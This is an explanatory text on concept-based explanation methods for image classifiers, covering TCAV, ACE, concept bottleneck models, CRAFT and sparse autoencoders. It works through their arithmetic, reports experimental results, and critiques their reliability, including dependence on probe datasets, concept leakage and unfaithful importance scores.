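A heatmap that highlights the liver can't show whether the network responds to fat or to the scanner's settings. To investigate this with a concept-based explanation, a clinician collects images of fatty livers and measures how the network's output depends on what those images have in common.

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), the method that Kim and colleagues introduced, answers three complaints about heatmaps:

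| Complaint | Design choice in TCAV |
|---|---|
| A pixel has no meaning on its own | The unit of explanation is a concept, which example pictures define |
| A map of one picture does not describe a class | A single score covers all the pictures of a class |
| The user cannot ask a heatmap a question | The user chooses the concept, even if it played no part in training |

Kim and colleagues also wanted a method that works on a trained network without retraining it and that people with little knowledge of machine learning can use.

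### TCAV step by step

TCAV can test whether stripes matter to the category "tiger cat", which the heatmap of the cat and the dog could not show. The test has six steps.

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The striped things need not be cats.
2. Choose a layer of the network, run all the pictures through it and record the layer's activations. Each picture x becomes a list of numbers, f(x).
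3. Train a linear classifier to separate the activations of the striped pictures from those of the random ones. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction v at right angles to the boundary, pointing to the striped side, with a length of 1.
4. For each picture of a tiger cat, calculate how fast the class score h rises as the activations move in the direction v. This is the directional derivative, S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.
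5. Count the pictures for which S(x) is positive. Their share is the TCAV score.
6. Repeat the procedure with other random pictures and test whether the scores are consistent.

With a layer of only two units, the arithmetic fits on one line. If the gradient for one picture is (0.3, −0.1) and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), then

S(x) = 0.3 · 0.6 + (−0.1) · 0.8 = 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10.

A small step towards "striped" therefore raises the "tiger cat" score, and the picture counts as positive. If 80 of 100 tiger-cat pictures are positive, the TCAV score is 0.8.

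The score would also be 0.8 if each of those 80 derivatives were only 0.0001, so it doesn't mean that stripes account for 80% of the prediction. The score can even be high when the mean derivative is negative. If 80 derivatives are 0.01 and the other 20 are −1, the score is still 0.8, but the mean is −0.192. Kim and colleagues mention that a different measure could take the sizes of the derivatives into account.

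Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, point out that the classifier and the derivative measure different things. If the classifier accurately separates striped pictures from random ones, the layer encodes stripes, but only the derivative shows whether the class score depends on them. A network might encode grass in photographs of dogs without using it to recognise the breed.

TCAV calculates a derivative as a plain gradient map does, but along one direction inside the network instead of for each pixel. Kim and colleagues call it a global perturbation method because it applies the logic of perturbation to the network's internal activations. The step is vanishingly small, so nobody has to choose a grey square or a blur. Like a gradient map, however, TCAV measures slopes rather than contributions. Gradient saturation can therefore make its derivatives zero, and the count in step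 5 treats zero like a negative value.

### Random sets and the significance test

Any set of pictures produces a CAV, even a random set. To guard against meaningless concepts, Kim and colleagues train the classifier many times, typically 500, with a different batch of random pictures each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean TCAV score differs from 0.5, the score they would expect if the concept had no consistent effect. In one layer of a network, "dotted" got a high score for zebras, but the CAVs for "dotted" failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept for zebras.

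Passing the test shows that an effect is consistent, but the effect may still be small. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 over 500 runs, the standard error is about 0.0045, so a mean of 0.52 passes easily. The runs also use the same concept pictures, so if all the striped pictures happen to show fabric, every run will measure stripes and fabric together.

Related concepts, such as brown and black hair, are also hard to separate because their CAVs point in similar directions. Kim and colleagues therefore also use relative CAVs, for which the classifier separates one concept from related ones instead of from random pictures. For stripes, for example, it separates striped textures from dotted and meshed ones.

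Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that under mild conditions the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. Their experiments on images, text, tables and multimodal data agreed with this. The variance of the TCAV score does not always fall in the same way. If a picture's true derivative is zero, more random pictures may shrink the error in the estimate from 0.1 to 0.001, but the estimate's sign is still random, and TCAV counts only the sign. The score might therefore be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Averaging the score over s independent runs reduces its variance in proportion to 1/s.

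Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one. Each picture contributes Φ(α · S(x)), where S(x) is the picture's derivative, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply the contribution rises. With α = 10, a derivative of 0.10 contributes 0.84 and one of 0.01 contributes 0.54. If a rerun changes the derivative from 0.01 to −0.01, the picture's contribution drops from 0.54 to 0.46, whereas in the original count it would drop from 1 to 0.

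They also question dividing the available pictures among many runs, because each CAV is then trained on fewer pictures and is noisier. They show that, if the quantities are normally distributed, one CAV trained on all the pictures with a suitable α gives the same average score as many separate runs and no more variance. This makes α another setting to choose, though they derive values for it from the same assumption.

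### What TCAV found in trained networks

Kim and colleagues first checked whether CAVs represent what their names suggest. They sorted pictures by how closely the model's activations matched a CAV. Sorting striped pictures by a "CEO" concept put pinstripes first, and sorting neckties by "model women" put women wearing neckties first. These examples are persuasive, but they also show that a CAV can pick up whatever usually accompanies a concept, such as the pinstripes chief executives wear.

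They then applied TCAV to two widely used image networks, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Many results were expected, such as the importance of red for fire engines. Others revealed biases involving concepts that were not training categories. The concept "female", for instance, was highly relevant to the class "apron". Using 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, they also found that arms mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested did. Earlier researchers had found less formal evidence of this when they generated a picture that strongly activated a neuron and saw an arm attached to the dumbbell.

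Such findings are hard to check because nobody knows what the networks use. The experiment with captioned pictures of cabs and cucumbers came closer to showing this. Kim and colleagues built one concept from pictures of the class and another from captions with the other pixels shuffled, then compared the TCAV scores with the networks' accuracy on pictures without captions. For cabs, the image concept's score and the accuracy were both high in all four networks. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable.

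The two measures could have disagreed, because removing a caption tests its whole contribution while TCAV measures only a slope, so their agreement supports the method. But the comparison covers only two classes and four networks, and Kim and colleagues present it as a plot, without a number for how closely the measures match. The captions were also an easy case, because the researchers had planted one alternative and knew which two concepts to compare.

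The medical test used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina, on a scale from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors look for signs such as microaneurysms or scars from laser treatment, and Kim and colleagues turned these signs into concepts. For grade 4, the signs doctors use had high TCAV scores, and an irrelevant sign had a low one.

One type of aneurysm had a fairly high score for grade 1, although it is more typical of grade 2. The network also often graded mild cases as grade 2, so the score suggested a reason for the mistake. A doctor who saw the result said she would like to tell the network to give this sign less weight in mild cases. Kim and colleagues did not test whether reducing the weight would correct the grades.

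### Finding concepts without labels

ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation) takes its candidate concepts from the images themselves. Ghorbani and colleagues applied it to the Inception V3 network, using 100 ImageNet classes.

1. Take 50 pictures of a class and divide each one into superpixels three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The large segments tend to contain whole objects, the middle ones parts and the small ones textures.
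2. Enlarge each segment to the size the network expects, fill the space around it with grey, and record the activations in a late layer.
3. Sort the segments into 25 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places each item in the cluster with the nearest centre. Keep the 40 segments closest to each centre.
4. Discard clusters that come from only a few pictures or contain few segments.
5. Calculate a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using its segments as the example pictures.

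Each class starts with 50 · (15 + 50 + 80) = 7,250 segments. The clustering relies on an earlier finding that pictures with similar activations in such networks also look similar to people. For example, asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van and forms a cluster, while a patch of grass from a single photograph drops out in step 4. The TCAV score then shows that the lettering "Police" matters and that the asphalt hardly does.

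ACE identified the players' jerseys, not the ball, as the most important concept for "basketball". Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training pictures and found a jersey in 48, which explains how the network could have learned this. For "carousel", the lights mattered more than the seats. The main advantage of ACE over TCAV is that it can find concepts like the jerseys without anyone suspecting them beforehand.

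Ghorbani and colleagues tested separately whether the clusters make sense to people and whether they matter to the network. In the first experiment, about 30 participants saw six image segments at a time and picked the one that did not belong. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. Participants were right 99% of the time for clusters from ACE and 97% for hand-labeled concepts. With 15 questions of each kind, the two-point difference is less than half a question per person, and both sets were so easy that the results are hardly enough to rank them.

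In a second experiment, 30 participants chose between four segments from one cluster and four random segments from the same class, and they chose the cluster 95.6% of the time. They also described the cluster in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% used one of the two most common words. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". Both descriptions fit the pictures, but they lead to different predictions about a photograph of a person facing away from the camera. The experiments show that the clusters are coherent and easy to recognise, but not which of two reasonable names describes what the network detects.

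To test the concepts' importance, Ghorbani and colleagues used 1,000 new photographs from the same classes. They assigned each segment to its nearest concept, then removed or added concepts in order of their TCAV scores. Removing the top five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had got right. Showing it only the top five gave roughly 80% of its original accuracy. For comparison, they also added and removed concepts in random and reverse order. This controls for the number of concepts but not the area they cover, and removing a concept that fills half the picture will reduce accuracy more than removing one that fills a corner. The test also alters pixels, so it has the same weaknesses as the deletion tests for heatmaps.

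Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether the concepts have to be in the right places, by scattering segments of a class's four most important concepts over a blank picture. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still recognised more than 80% of these collages, and for over half of the classes it recognised more than 40%. Random guessing among 1,000 categories would succeed 0.1% of the time. A few pieces of zebra skin are apparently enough for the network to recognise a zebra, even without four legs and a head. The result also supports the concepts that ACE had found.

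ACE can split what a person would call one concept into several, such as wavy, calm and shiny sea. Some of its clusters look incoherent, though none of these ranked among the top five for any of the 100 classes. Because it works with segments, it misses properties such as symmetry or the number of objects.

### Models that predict through concepts

TCAV and ACE explain networks after training. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, build the concepts into the network instead. The first part, g, predicts a list of named concepts from the picture, and the second part, f, predicts the label from that list alone:

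prediction = f(g(x)).

For an X-ray of a knee, g estimates signs such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint, and f turns these estimates into a grade for arthritis. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can set its value to zero and have f recalculate the grade. The change in the grade shows exactly how much the estimate for the spur affected the model's answer, but not how g arrived at that estimate.

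Training requires pictures with labels for the concepts as well as the final category. Developers can train the two parts separately or together. Joint training minimises

error in the label + λ · (sum of the errors in the concepts),

where λ sets how strictly the middle of the network has to follow the named concepts.

Koh and colleagues tested the design, which forces a network to work through concepts, on 36,369 examples of knee X-rays with ten concepts and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts. On the X-rays, the jointly trained model had a typical error of 0.418 on a scale from 0 to 3, slightly better than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. On the birds, it was wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. Training the two parts separately raised the error on birds to about 24%.

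Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrections came from the dataset's labels, not from radiologists working with the model, and Koh and colleagues say that studies with people would have to confirm the benefit. A model that predicted well did not always benefit from corrections. When they set λ to 0.01 for the X-rays, the model's intermediate values no longer matched the real concepts well, and replacing them with the correct values made the predicted grades slightly less accurate.

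In the same study, Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read the concepts from an ordinary network's activations, much as TCAV does in its third step. For birds, these classifiers were wrong about 9% of the time, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. An ordinary network may not represent a concept along a single clean direction, in which case a CAV represents it poorly.

Concepts gave some protection against shortcuts, such as identifying a bird by its background. Koh and colleagues paired each bird species with its own type of background for training, then changed the pairings for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the jointly trained bottleneck model misidentified 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as wing colour, so it appears against many backgrounds, and the background is less useful for predicting the concept than for predicting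 the species. Koh and colleagues do not expect every set of concepts to help.

Koh and colleagues set the bird labels by majority vote for each species, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got that label. A training label can therefore name a part that is hidden by another bird or a branch. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) allowed for this in a study of people working with such a model. For a task with two species of sparrow and six concepts, including "striped breast" and "yellow nape", it used only photographs in which all the relevant parts of the bird were clearly visible.

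### Splitting activations into several concepts

ACE puts each segment into one cluster, although a piece of a tiger cat may show both stripes and fur. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, use non-negative matrix factorisation, which can describe one piece of a picture as a mixture of concepts. They cut rectangular crops from the pictures and enlarge them, which avoids the grey surroundings that ACE adds. The activations of all the crops form a table A, with one row per crop, and the method looks for two smaller tables such that

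A ≈ U · Wᵀ, with no negative numbers in U or W.

W contains the concept directions, and U gives the amount of each concept in each crop. Suppose the layer has two units, and the directions are (1, 2) for stripes and (1, 1) for fur. A crop with activations (3, 5) is then 2 · (1, 2) + 1 · (1, 1), or two parts stripes and one part fur. A person names each direction by looking at the crops with the highest values for it.

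If a concept is hard to understand, Fel and colleagues take the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and repeat the factorisation in an earlier layer. This can divide a vague concept into more specific ones. A heatmap for each concept shows where it appears in a picture, so the explanation gives both the concept's location and a set of similar crops for comparison.

To measure importance, CRAFT turns down the concepts at random and records how much the output varies. The score of concept i, its total Sobol index, is

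(average variance left when every concept except i is fixed) / (total variance of the output).

This method perturbs concepts, so it has the same difficulty with interactions. If the concepts in the two cat networks are the left and the right ear, and a mask switches each on or off with equal probability, the output has a variance of 3/16 in both networks. Each ear affects the output in only one of the other ear's two states. The variance is 1/4 in that state and 0 in the other, so it averages 1/8. Each ear therefore scores (1/8) / (3/16) = 2/3, whether the network needs one ear or both. CRAFT's masks can take any value between 0 and 1, but its scores still have no entry for the interaction.

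Fel and colleagues chose this score because TCAV depends on gradients, which are noisy in deep networks. When they removed concepts in order of importance, the output changed faster with the Sobol ranking than with the TCAV ranking. Such a test favors scores that are computed by removing concepts, for the reason Han and colleagues gave for pixels.

They also compared CRAFT and ACE with heatmaps, using Colin and colleagues' test of how well people predict a network's answers. The results below are the participants' accuracy divided by that of people who had seen no explanations, so 1 means no benefit:

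| Explanation | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, with concept heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

ACE helped less than occlusion in all three tasks, although Ghorbani and colleagues had proposed it to remedy the faults of such methods. CRAFT led clearly on the wolves but only slightly on the leaves, and its concepts were more useful with heatmaps than alone. No method helped with the foxes. Some researchers developed both the benchmark and CRAFT, so an independent replication would be valuable.

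### A common framework and sparse autoencoders

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that ACE, CRAFT and principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data, all approximate the activations A by a product of two matrices, but under different constraints. ACE allows one concept per segment, CRAFT allows mixtures of concepts without negative amounts, and principal component analysis requires the concept directions to be at right angles to each other.

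The rules involve a trade-off between reproducing the activations accurately and finding stable concepts. On ResNet-50, principal component analysis had the lowest relative error in reproducing the activations, at 0.54, compared with 0.57 for the non-negative version and 0.66 for k-means. But its concepts changed most when the researchers extracted them again from other pictures. It scored 0.38 on a measure of instability, compared with 0.14 for the non-negative version and 0.08 for k-means. The concepts a user sees therefore depend partly on the algorithm, even for the same network and layer.

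The second half of their framework treats the importance of concepts as feature attribution, with concepts in place of pixels. Occlusion, for example, becomes setting one concept's amount to zero. In the last layer before the class scores, several methods then agree. The score there is a weighted sum of the activations, so if a picture contains an amount uᵢ of concept i, with direction vᵢ, and the class has weights w, the concept contributes

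uᵢ · (vᵢ · w).

Occlusion and gradient times input both return exactly this number. Fel and colleagues prove that these two methods, along with Integrated Gradients and RISE, give the best possible ranking in their deletion test at this layer. The slope vᵢ · w is the same for every picture, so a TCAV score calculated at this layer can only be 0 or 1. After an earlier layer, the rest of the network is not linear, so the methods can disagree, as they do for pixels.

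Because each picture has its own scores, the scores can also show how the concepts a network relies on vary within a class. For "lemon", peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of the pictures. When the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network classified only 40% of the pictures correctly. An orange that the network misclassified as a lemon had the same peel texture. TCAV's single score for the class would not show these differences between pictures.

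Much of the newer work uses sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder is a small network that translates activations into a list of numbers and reconstructs the activations from that list. In a sparse autoencoder, only a few of the numbers can be nonzero for any input, so each should come to represent something specific. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes this approach as general enough to include principal component analysis and k-means. The translation into concepts can be complicated, but the reconstruction is just a weighted sum, as in CRAFT.

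*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders, already common for language models, to vision transformers. It trains them on activations from randomly chosen image patches and treats the features they learn as hypotheses to test. Other papers focus on the design of the dictionary, the set of directions an autoencoder learns. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) aims to make the dictionary more stable, and *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) arranges features in blocks instead of treating each one separately.

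A TCAV concept has a name from the start, but someone has to interpret a sparse autoencoder feature by looking at the patches that activate it most strongly and deciding what they have in common, much as a viewer of a heatmap decides what the bright area means. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing the features with concepts that people have already labeled.

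## Whether concept-based explanations avoid the same faults

Users of TCAV choose the pictures that illustrate a concept, and users of sparse autoencoders have to name the features that the program finds. People also have to interpret heatmaps themselves, so the three claims from 2019 about reliability, confirmation bias, and understanding and trust may also apply to concept-based explanations.

### New example pictures, new explanations

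A concept method needs a probe dataset, which is a collection of pictures in which someone has labelled the concepts. These pictures seldom come from the network's own training data. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same network with two probe datasets, ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and Pascal (10,103 pictures). The network sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

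One of the methods they tested fits a weighted sum of labelled concepts to the network's predictions. The top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with the ADE20k dataset, but plaything and road with Pascal. The "corn field" prediction depended on field, plant, sky and streetlight with one dataset, and on tire, sky, dog, water and signboard with the other.

Another method, NetDissect, labels individual units inside a network with the concept they respond to most. Of 123 units, 60 got very different labels depending on whether the dataset was ADE20k or Pascal. One unit was labeled a "pool table" detector with ADE20k and a "horse" detector with Pascal.

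For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the concept activation vectors that two datasets produced for the same 32 concepts. A classifier could recognise these concepts well with either dataset, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

Two vectors for the same concept can be at right angles and still give directional derivatives of the same sign for a picture. In a layer with two units, take the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). If the gradient of the class score is (0.3, −0.1), the directional derivatives are 0.10 and 0.30, so the picture counts in favour of the concept with either vector. If the gradient is (0.1, 0.3), they are 0.30 and −0.10, so the picture counts in favour only with the first vector. Low similarity between the vectors therefore makes conflicting TCAV scores possible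 but does not prove that they occur.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the datasets' different contents cause the disagreement. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. They conclude that an explanation holds only for pictures like those in the probe dataset, and they recommend a probe dataset that resembles the training data, though few datasets have concept labels. The restriction to similar pictures weakens a main selling point of concept methods, which is that they describe a whole class. Like the baseline in occlusion, the probe dataset comes from outside the network and affects what the score means. It is harder to report than a baseline such as grey, because collections of photographs can differ in many ways.

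People can also tamper with concept explanations. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that altering the example pictures can change TCAV's output. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* describes how Sinha and colleagues changed input pictures so that a concept bottleneck model reported different concepts but the same label. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou had shown the same kind of fragility in gradient maps.

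### Concepts that are hard to detect or absent

If a network recognises a bedroom by its bed, it must be able to detect beds. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore compared how well classifiers learn concepts and classes, using a measure of precision that adjusts for how common each one is. The median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. For photographs of birds, it was 2.3% for concepts such as wing colour and 65.9% for species.

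For all ten scenes examined, the explanation included at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene itself. For example, the class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five most important concepts in one method's explanation of it all scored lower: toilet 39.9%, shower 18.8%, countertop 12.6%, bathtub 11.1% and screen door 9.6%.

The comparison is somewhat unequal, because a whole network was trained to recognize the scenes, while each concept had only a linear classifier on top of another network's features. However, Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant difference when they took the features from a network trained on the scenes. A concept may also score badly because it is small or half hidden in many pictures, yet still help the network where it is clearly visible. The result is a reason to doubt such explanations, but it doesn't prove them wrong.

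A more direct check is whether the supposedly important concept is in the picture at all. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) applied this check to post-hoc concept bottleneck models. These models start from a trained network, measure the amount of each concept with concept activation vectors, and use a new final layer to predict the class from those amounts. The test used photographs of 200 bird species with labels for 112 concepts.

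The concept that contributed most to each prediction was present in only 49.3% of the test pictures, and in 55.4% of those the model classified correctly. For one American redstart, the top concept was "white throat", although the bird's throat was black.

Some of these cases may be legitimate. A concept's contribution is its measured amount multiplied by its weight for the class. If the amount for "white throat" is −0.5 and its weight for "redstart" is −2, the contribution is +1, so the lack of a white throat counts as evidence for a redstart. The Integrated Gradients map of a handwritten zero highlighted the empty middle for a similar reason. But a reader who sees only the words "white throat" will think the bird has one.

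Aysel and colleagues also drew a heatmap for each concept and checked whether its brightest area contained the centre of the right body part. The brightest twelfth of the picture contained it for 13.3% of the top concepts, compared with about 8% for an area of that size chosen at random. The brightest half contained it for 59.0%, compared with 50% by chance. In one case, the heatmap for "blue crown" highlighted the area around the leg.

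### Whether the concepts add up to the output

A reader given a list of concepts with importance scores may reason that the network answered "tiger cat" because the picture has many stripes and stripes matter a lot. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, test whether combining the concepts and scores in this way gives the right result. Their measure, SURF, multiplies the amount of each concept in a picture by its importance for a class, adds up the products and compares the total with the network's score for that class. It does this for every class, including those the network did not choose.

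SURF works on the network's last layer, where each class score really is a weighted sum. A perfect explanation therefore exists, consisting of the layer's own weights. One version of the error compares probabilities:

error = ½ · Σ |p − p̂|,

where p is the network's probability for a class and p̂ is the one that follows from the explanation. If the network gives 0.7 to "tiger cat", 0.2 to "tabby" and 0.1 to "boxer", and the explanation implies 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the error is ½ · (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2. A fifth of the probability is in the wrong place.

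Before using the measure, Kumar and Ahuja checked it with a test similar to the weight-randomisation test for saliency maps. The error was 0 when the explanation was the network's own weights. It rose to 0.862 when they replaced the importance scores with random numbers, and to 0.883 when they made the concepts random too. Two older measures failed this check. One rated explanations with random importance scores as perfect because it does not use those scores. The other trains an extra network, with about a million parameters, to compensate for the difference between the concepts and the activations. One version reproduced the network's top class for 9% of pictures with the perfect explanation and for 97.6% with the random one.

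They then compared seven methods that find their own concepts, with five concepts per class, on a ResNet-50 that recognises 101 kinds of object:

| Method | Error in probabilities | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

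MCD and HU-MCD describe each concept by several directions instead of one, and ICE is an earlier relative of CRAFT. The last column shows why testing only the top class can make a method look better than it is. ICE nearly always identifies the right class but misplaces more than 60% of the probability.

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. They suggest that one cause is that most methods look for a class's concepts only in pictures of that class. The concepts for "tiger cat" then describe pictures of dogs badly, but SURF also checks the "tiger cat" score for those pictures. For CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO, at least one of the two error measures hardly improved or got worse as the number of concepts grew.

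The verdict is especially harsh on CRAFT, whose importance scores are shares of variance and were never meant as weights in a sum. In both cat networks, for instance, each ear scored 2/3, so the scores add up to 4/3, although the output with both ears visible is 1. A large SURF error shows that readers cannot reconstruct the output from such scores, but they may still rank the concepts correctly. Kumar and Ahuja answer that a person should plausibly be able to calculate the output from the explanation, since an explanation that needs a complicated formula for this only replaces one thing that is hard to understand with another.

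### An audit of concepts in retinal photographs

*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) audited two programs that report concepts in photographs of the retina: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. MedSAM outlines regions of medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, answers questions about a picture.

The audit used 40 photographs, ten from each of four public collections. For each one, the researchers blacked out 50 different combinations of about seven superpixels and recorded how the program's confidence in each concept changed. If a program gets "blood vessels" from the vessels, its confidence should change most when the black patches affect them. The correlation between the two, over the four collections, was:

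| Concept | MedSAM | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 0.41 to 0.62 | 0.18 to 0.45 |
| Blood vessels | 0.13 to 0.50 | 0.58 to 0.71 |
| Optic disc | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.17 to 0.38 |

Neither program was better on every concept, so a good result for one concept is weak evidence about another. The researchers also added a date or a hospital logo to the photographs and measured how much of the explanation stayed the same, from 0 for none to 1 for all. For MedSAM on blood vessels, the overlap was 0.66 to 0.72 with the date and 0.25 to 0.43 with the logo. For Qwen on lesions, it was at least 0.98 with the date and at least 0.67 with the logo. An irrelevant mark can therefore change a concept explanation, much as a text tag can change what a heatmap highlights.

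These figures come from only a few images. The audit's black patches can also cause missingness bias, as they do for LIME, and Mollapour and colleagues acknowledge that such masks can create unrealistic images. The audit involved no diagnosis, so it shows whether a reported concept depends on the correct part of the eye, but not whether a diagnostic model would use that concept.

The researchers had also wanted to include Google's Gemini, but thousands of slightly altered retinal images apparently triggered the provider's safety or usage restrictions. This suggests that outsiders may find commercial models hard to audit this way.

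### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model predicts the label from concept values alone, but those values can also carry other information, which researchers call leakage. Its explanations can therefore still raise such doubts. The 2025 survey describes leakage as the most fundamental drawback of models that learn from labelled concepts.

Suppose a model has to distinguish crows from ravens using only the concept "black wings". Both birds have black wings, so a correct label is the same for both. But the first part of the model, which estimates the concept, can output 0.95 for crows and 0.85 for ravens, and the second part can answer "crow" whenever the value is above 0.9. The model then identifies every bird correctly, and every wing estimate still rounds to 1, the correct value. Reading "black wings: 0.95" as the reason for "crow" therefore doesn't explain how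 the model separates the two birds.

Joint training encourages leakage, because it rewards any difference in the concept values that improves the label prediction. Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If a user sets the value to exactly 1 for both birds, the model calls both crows. Leakage would explain why Koh and colleagues found that a model trained with little weight on matching the concepts graded knee X-rays slightly less accurately when they corrected its concepts.

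According to the survey, Mahinpei and colleagues found in 2021 that joint training caused substantial leakage even when the concepts were explicitly decorrelated. The survey also reports that when Raman and colleagues covered the part of a picture that showed a concept, the models still output values for it. A model may have inferred black wings from a black head, which is a sensible guess about the bird, but the user will believe that the model detected the wings. Training on species-wide concept labels, like those in Koh and colleagues' bird data, can lead models to make such inferences.

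One remedy is to add unlabelled concepts that can carry the extra information. Another is to add a side channel that lets the final step use the picture directly. Both reduce the need for the named concepts to carry that information, but the named concepts then no longer account for the whole prediction. The survey compares ten designs on six desirable properties, including resistance to leakage and to small changes in the input, and finds that no design has all six.

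### Where the user's expectations enter

The clinician who saw a highlighted liver and concluded that the model had detected fat could test that belief with TCAV. Suppose they collect pictures of fatty livers and get a high, statistically significant score. If the model responds to brightness, and the fatty livers in the examples are brighter than the random pictures, the concept vector points partly towards brightness, and the score is high for that reason. The concept "bright liver" might have scored just as well, but the clinician did not think to test it.

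A clinician's expectation affects how they read a heatmap, but with TCAV it affects which concept they test and which pictures they choose to represent it. The result is a number that looks independent of the clinician. Kumar and Ahuja also warn that any fixed vocabulary of concepts may bias the explanation and miss important parts of the model's computation.

Methods that find concepts automatically postpone the problem until someone has to name the concepts. A program may group bright pieces of liver together, but the clinician who names the group will think of "fat" first. In Ghorbani and colleagues' experiment, where nothing was at stake, participants gave the same cluster different names.

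This argument is based only on how the methods work, so it needs an experiment to confirm it. The two-group experiment suggested for heatmaps would also work here, with participants choosing concepts or naming clusters.

The significance test used in concept methods removes directions that have no consistent effect, but it does not help the clinician in the liver example, because the effect there is real and only its name is wrong. Irrelevant concepts can also pass the test by chance if a user tries many of them. A user who tests 20 irrelevant concepts at the 5% level has a 64% chance that at least one will pass, if the tests are independent and the user does not correct for multiple testing.

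Automatic discovery depends less on which concepts people think to test, so it can find ones that nobody suspected, such as the jerseys in pictures of basketball. But it can also miss concepts. Fel and colleagues note that principal component analysis finds directions in which pictures differ, so it may miss the dog's head if every picture of a dog shows one.

The most convincing reply is that a concept test can fail. A heatmap always has a brightest area, and a determined viewer can usually make sense of it, whereas a TCAV score can be no different from chance. The clinician could predict that fat will matter more than brightness, and build the concept vector from fatty livers and equally bright healthy ones. If the score is no better than chance, the prediction has failed. But this works only if someone supplies the rival concept, as the hand X-rays with planted artefacts showed. Heatmap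 users can also write down predictions, as Cinà and colleagues showed with SHAP, although a hypothesis about fat is easier to express in concepts than in pixels.

### How people do with concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues ran an online study with 125 participants to measure how many concepts people can handle. Three groups saw a picture with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked the ones present in the picture. The interface turned the marks into scores for four classes, and the participants then said which class they thought the model had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example pictures for each class instead of concepts.

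| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Model's answer predicted | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

For the concept groups, the third column is based on the class that scored highest under the participant's marks. The researchers used only pictures for which correct marks would have given the model's answer, so someone who recognised every concept would have scored 100%. Concepts did slightly better than example pictures. If the groups were about equally large, the 4.8-point difference between the first and last rows has a standard error of about seven points.

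When participants could choose between explanations of different lengths, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64. Existing methods often use more. The standard bottleneck model for birds has 112 concepts, and NetDissect draws on 1,197. Developers who want to find a fault might accept longer lists than these participants, who knew little about machine learning.

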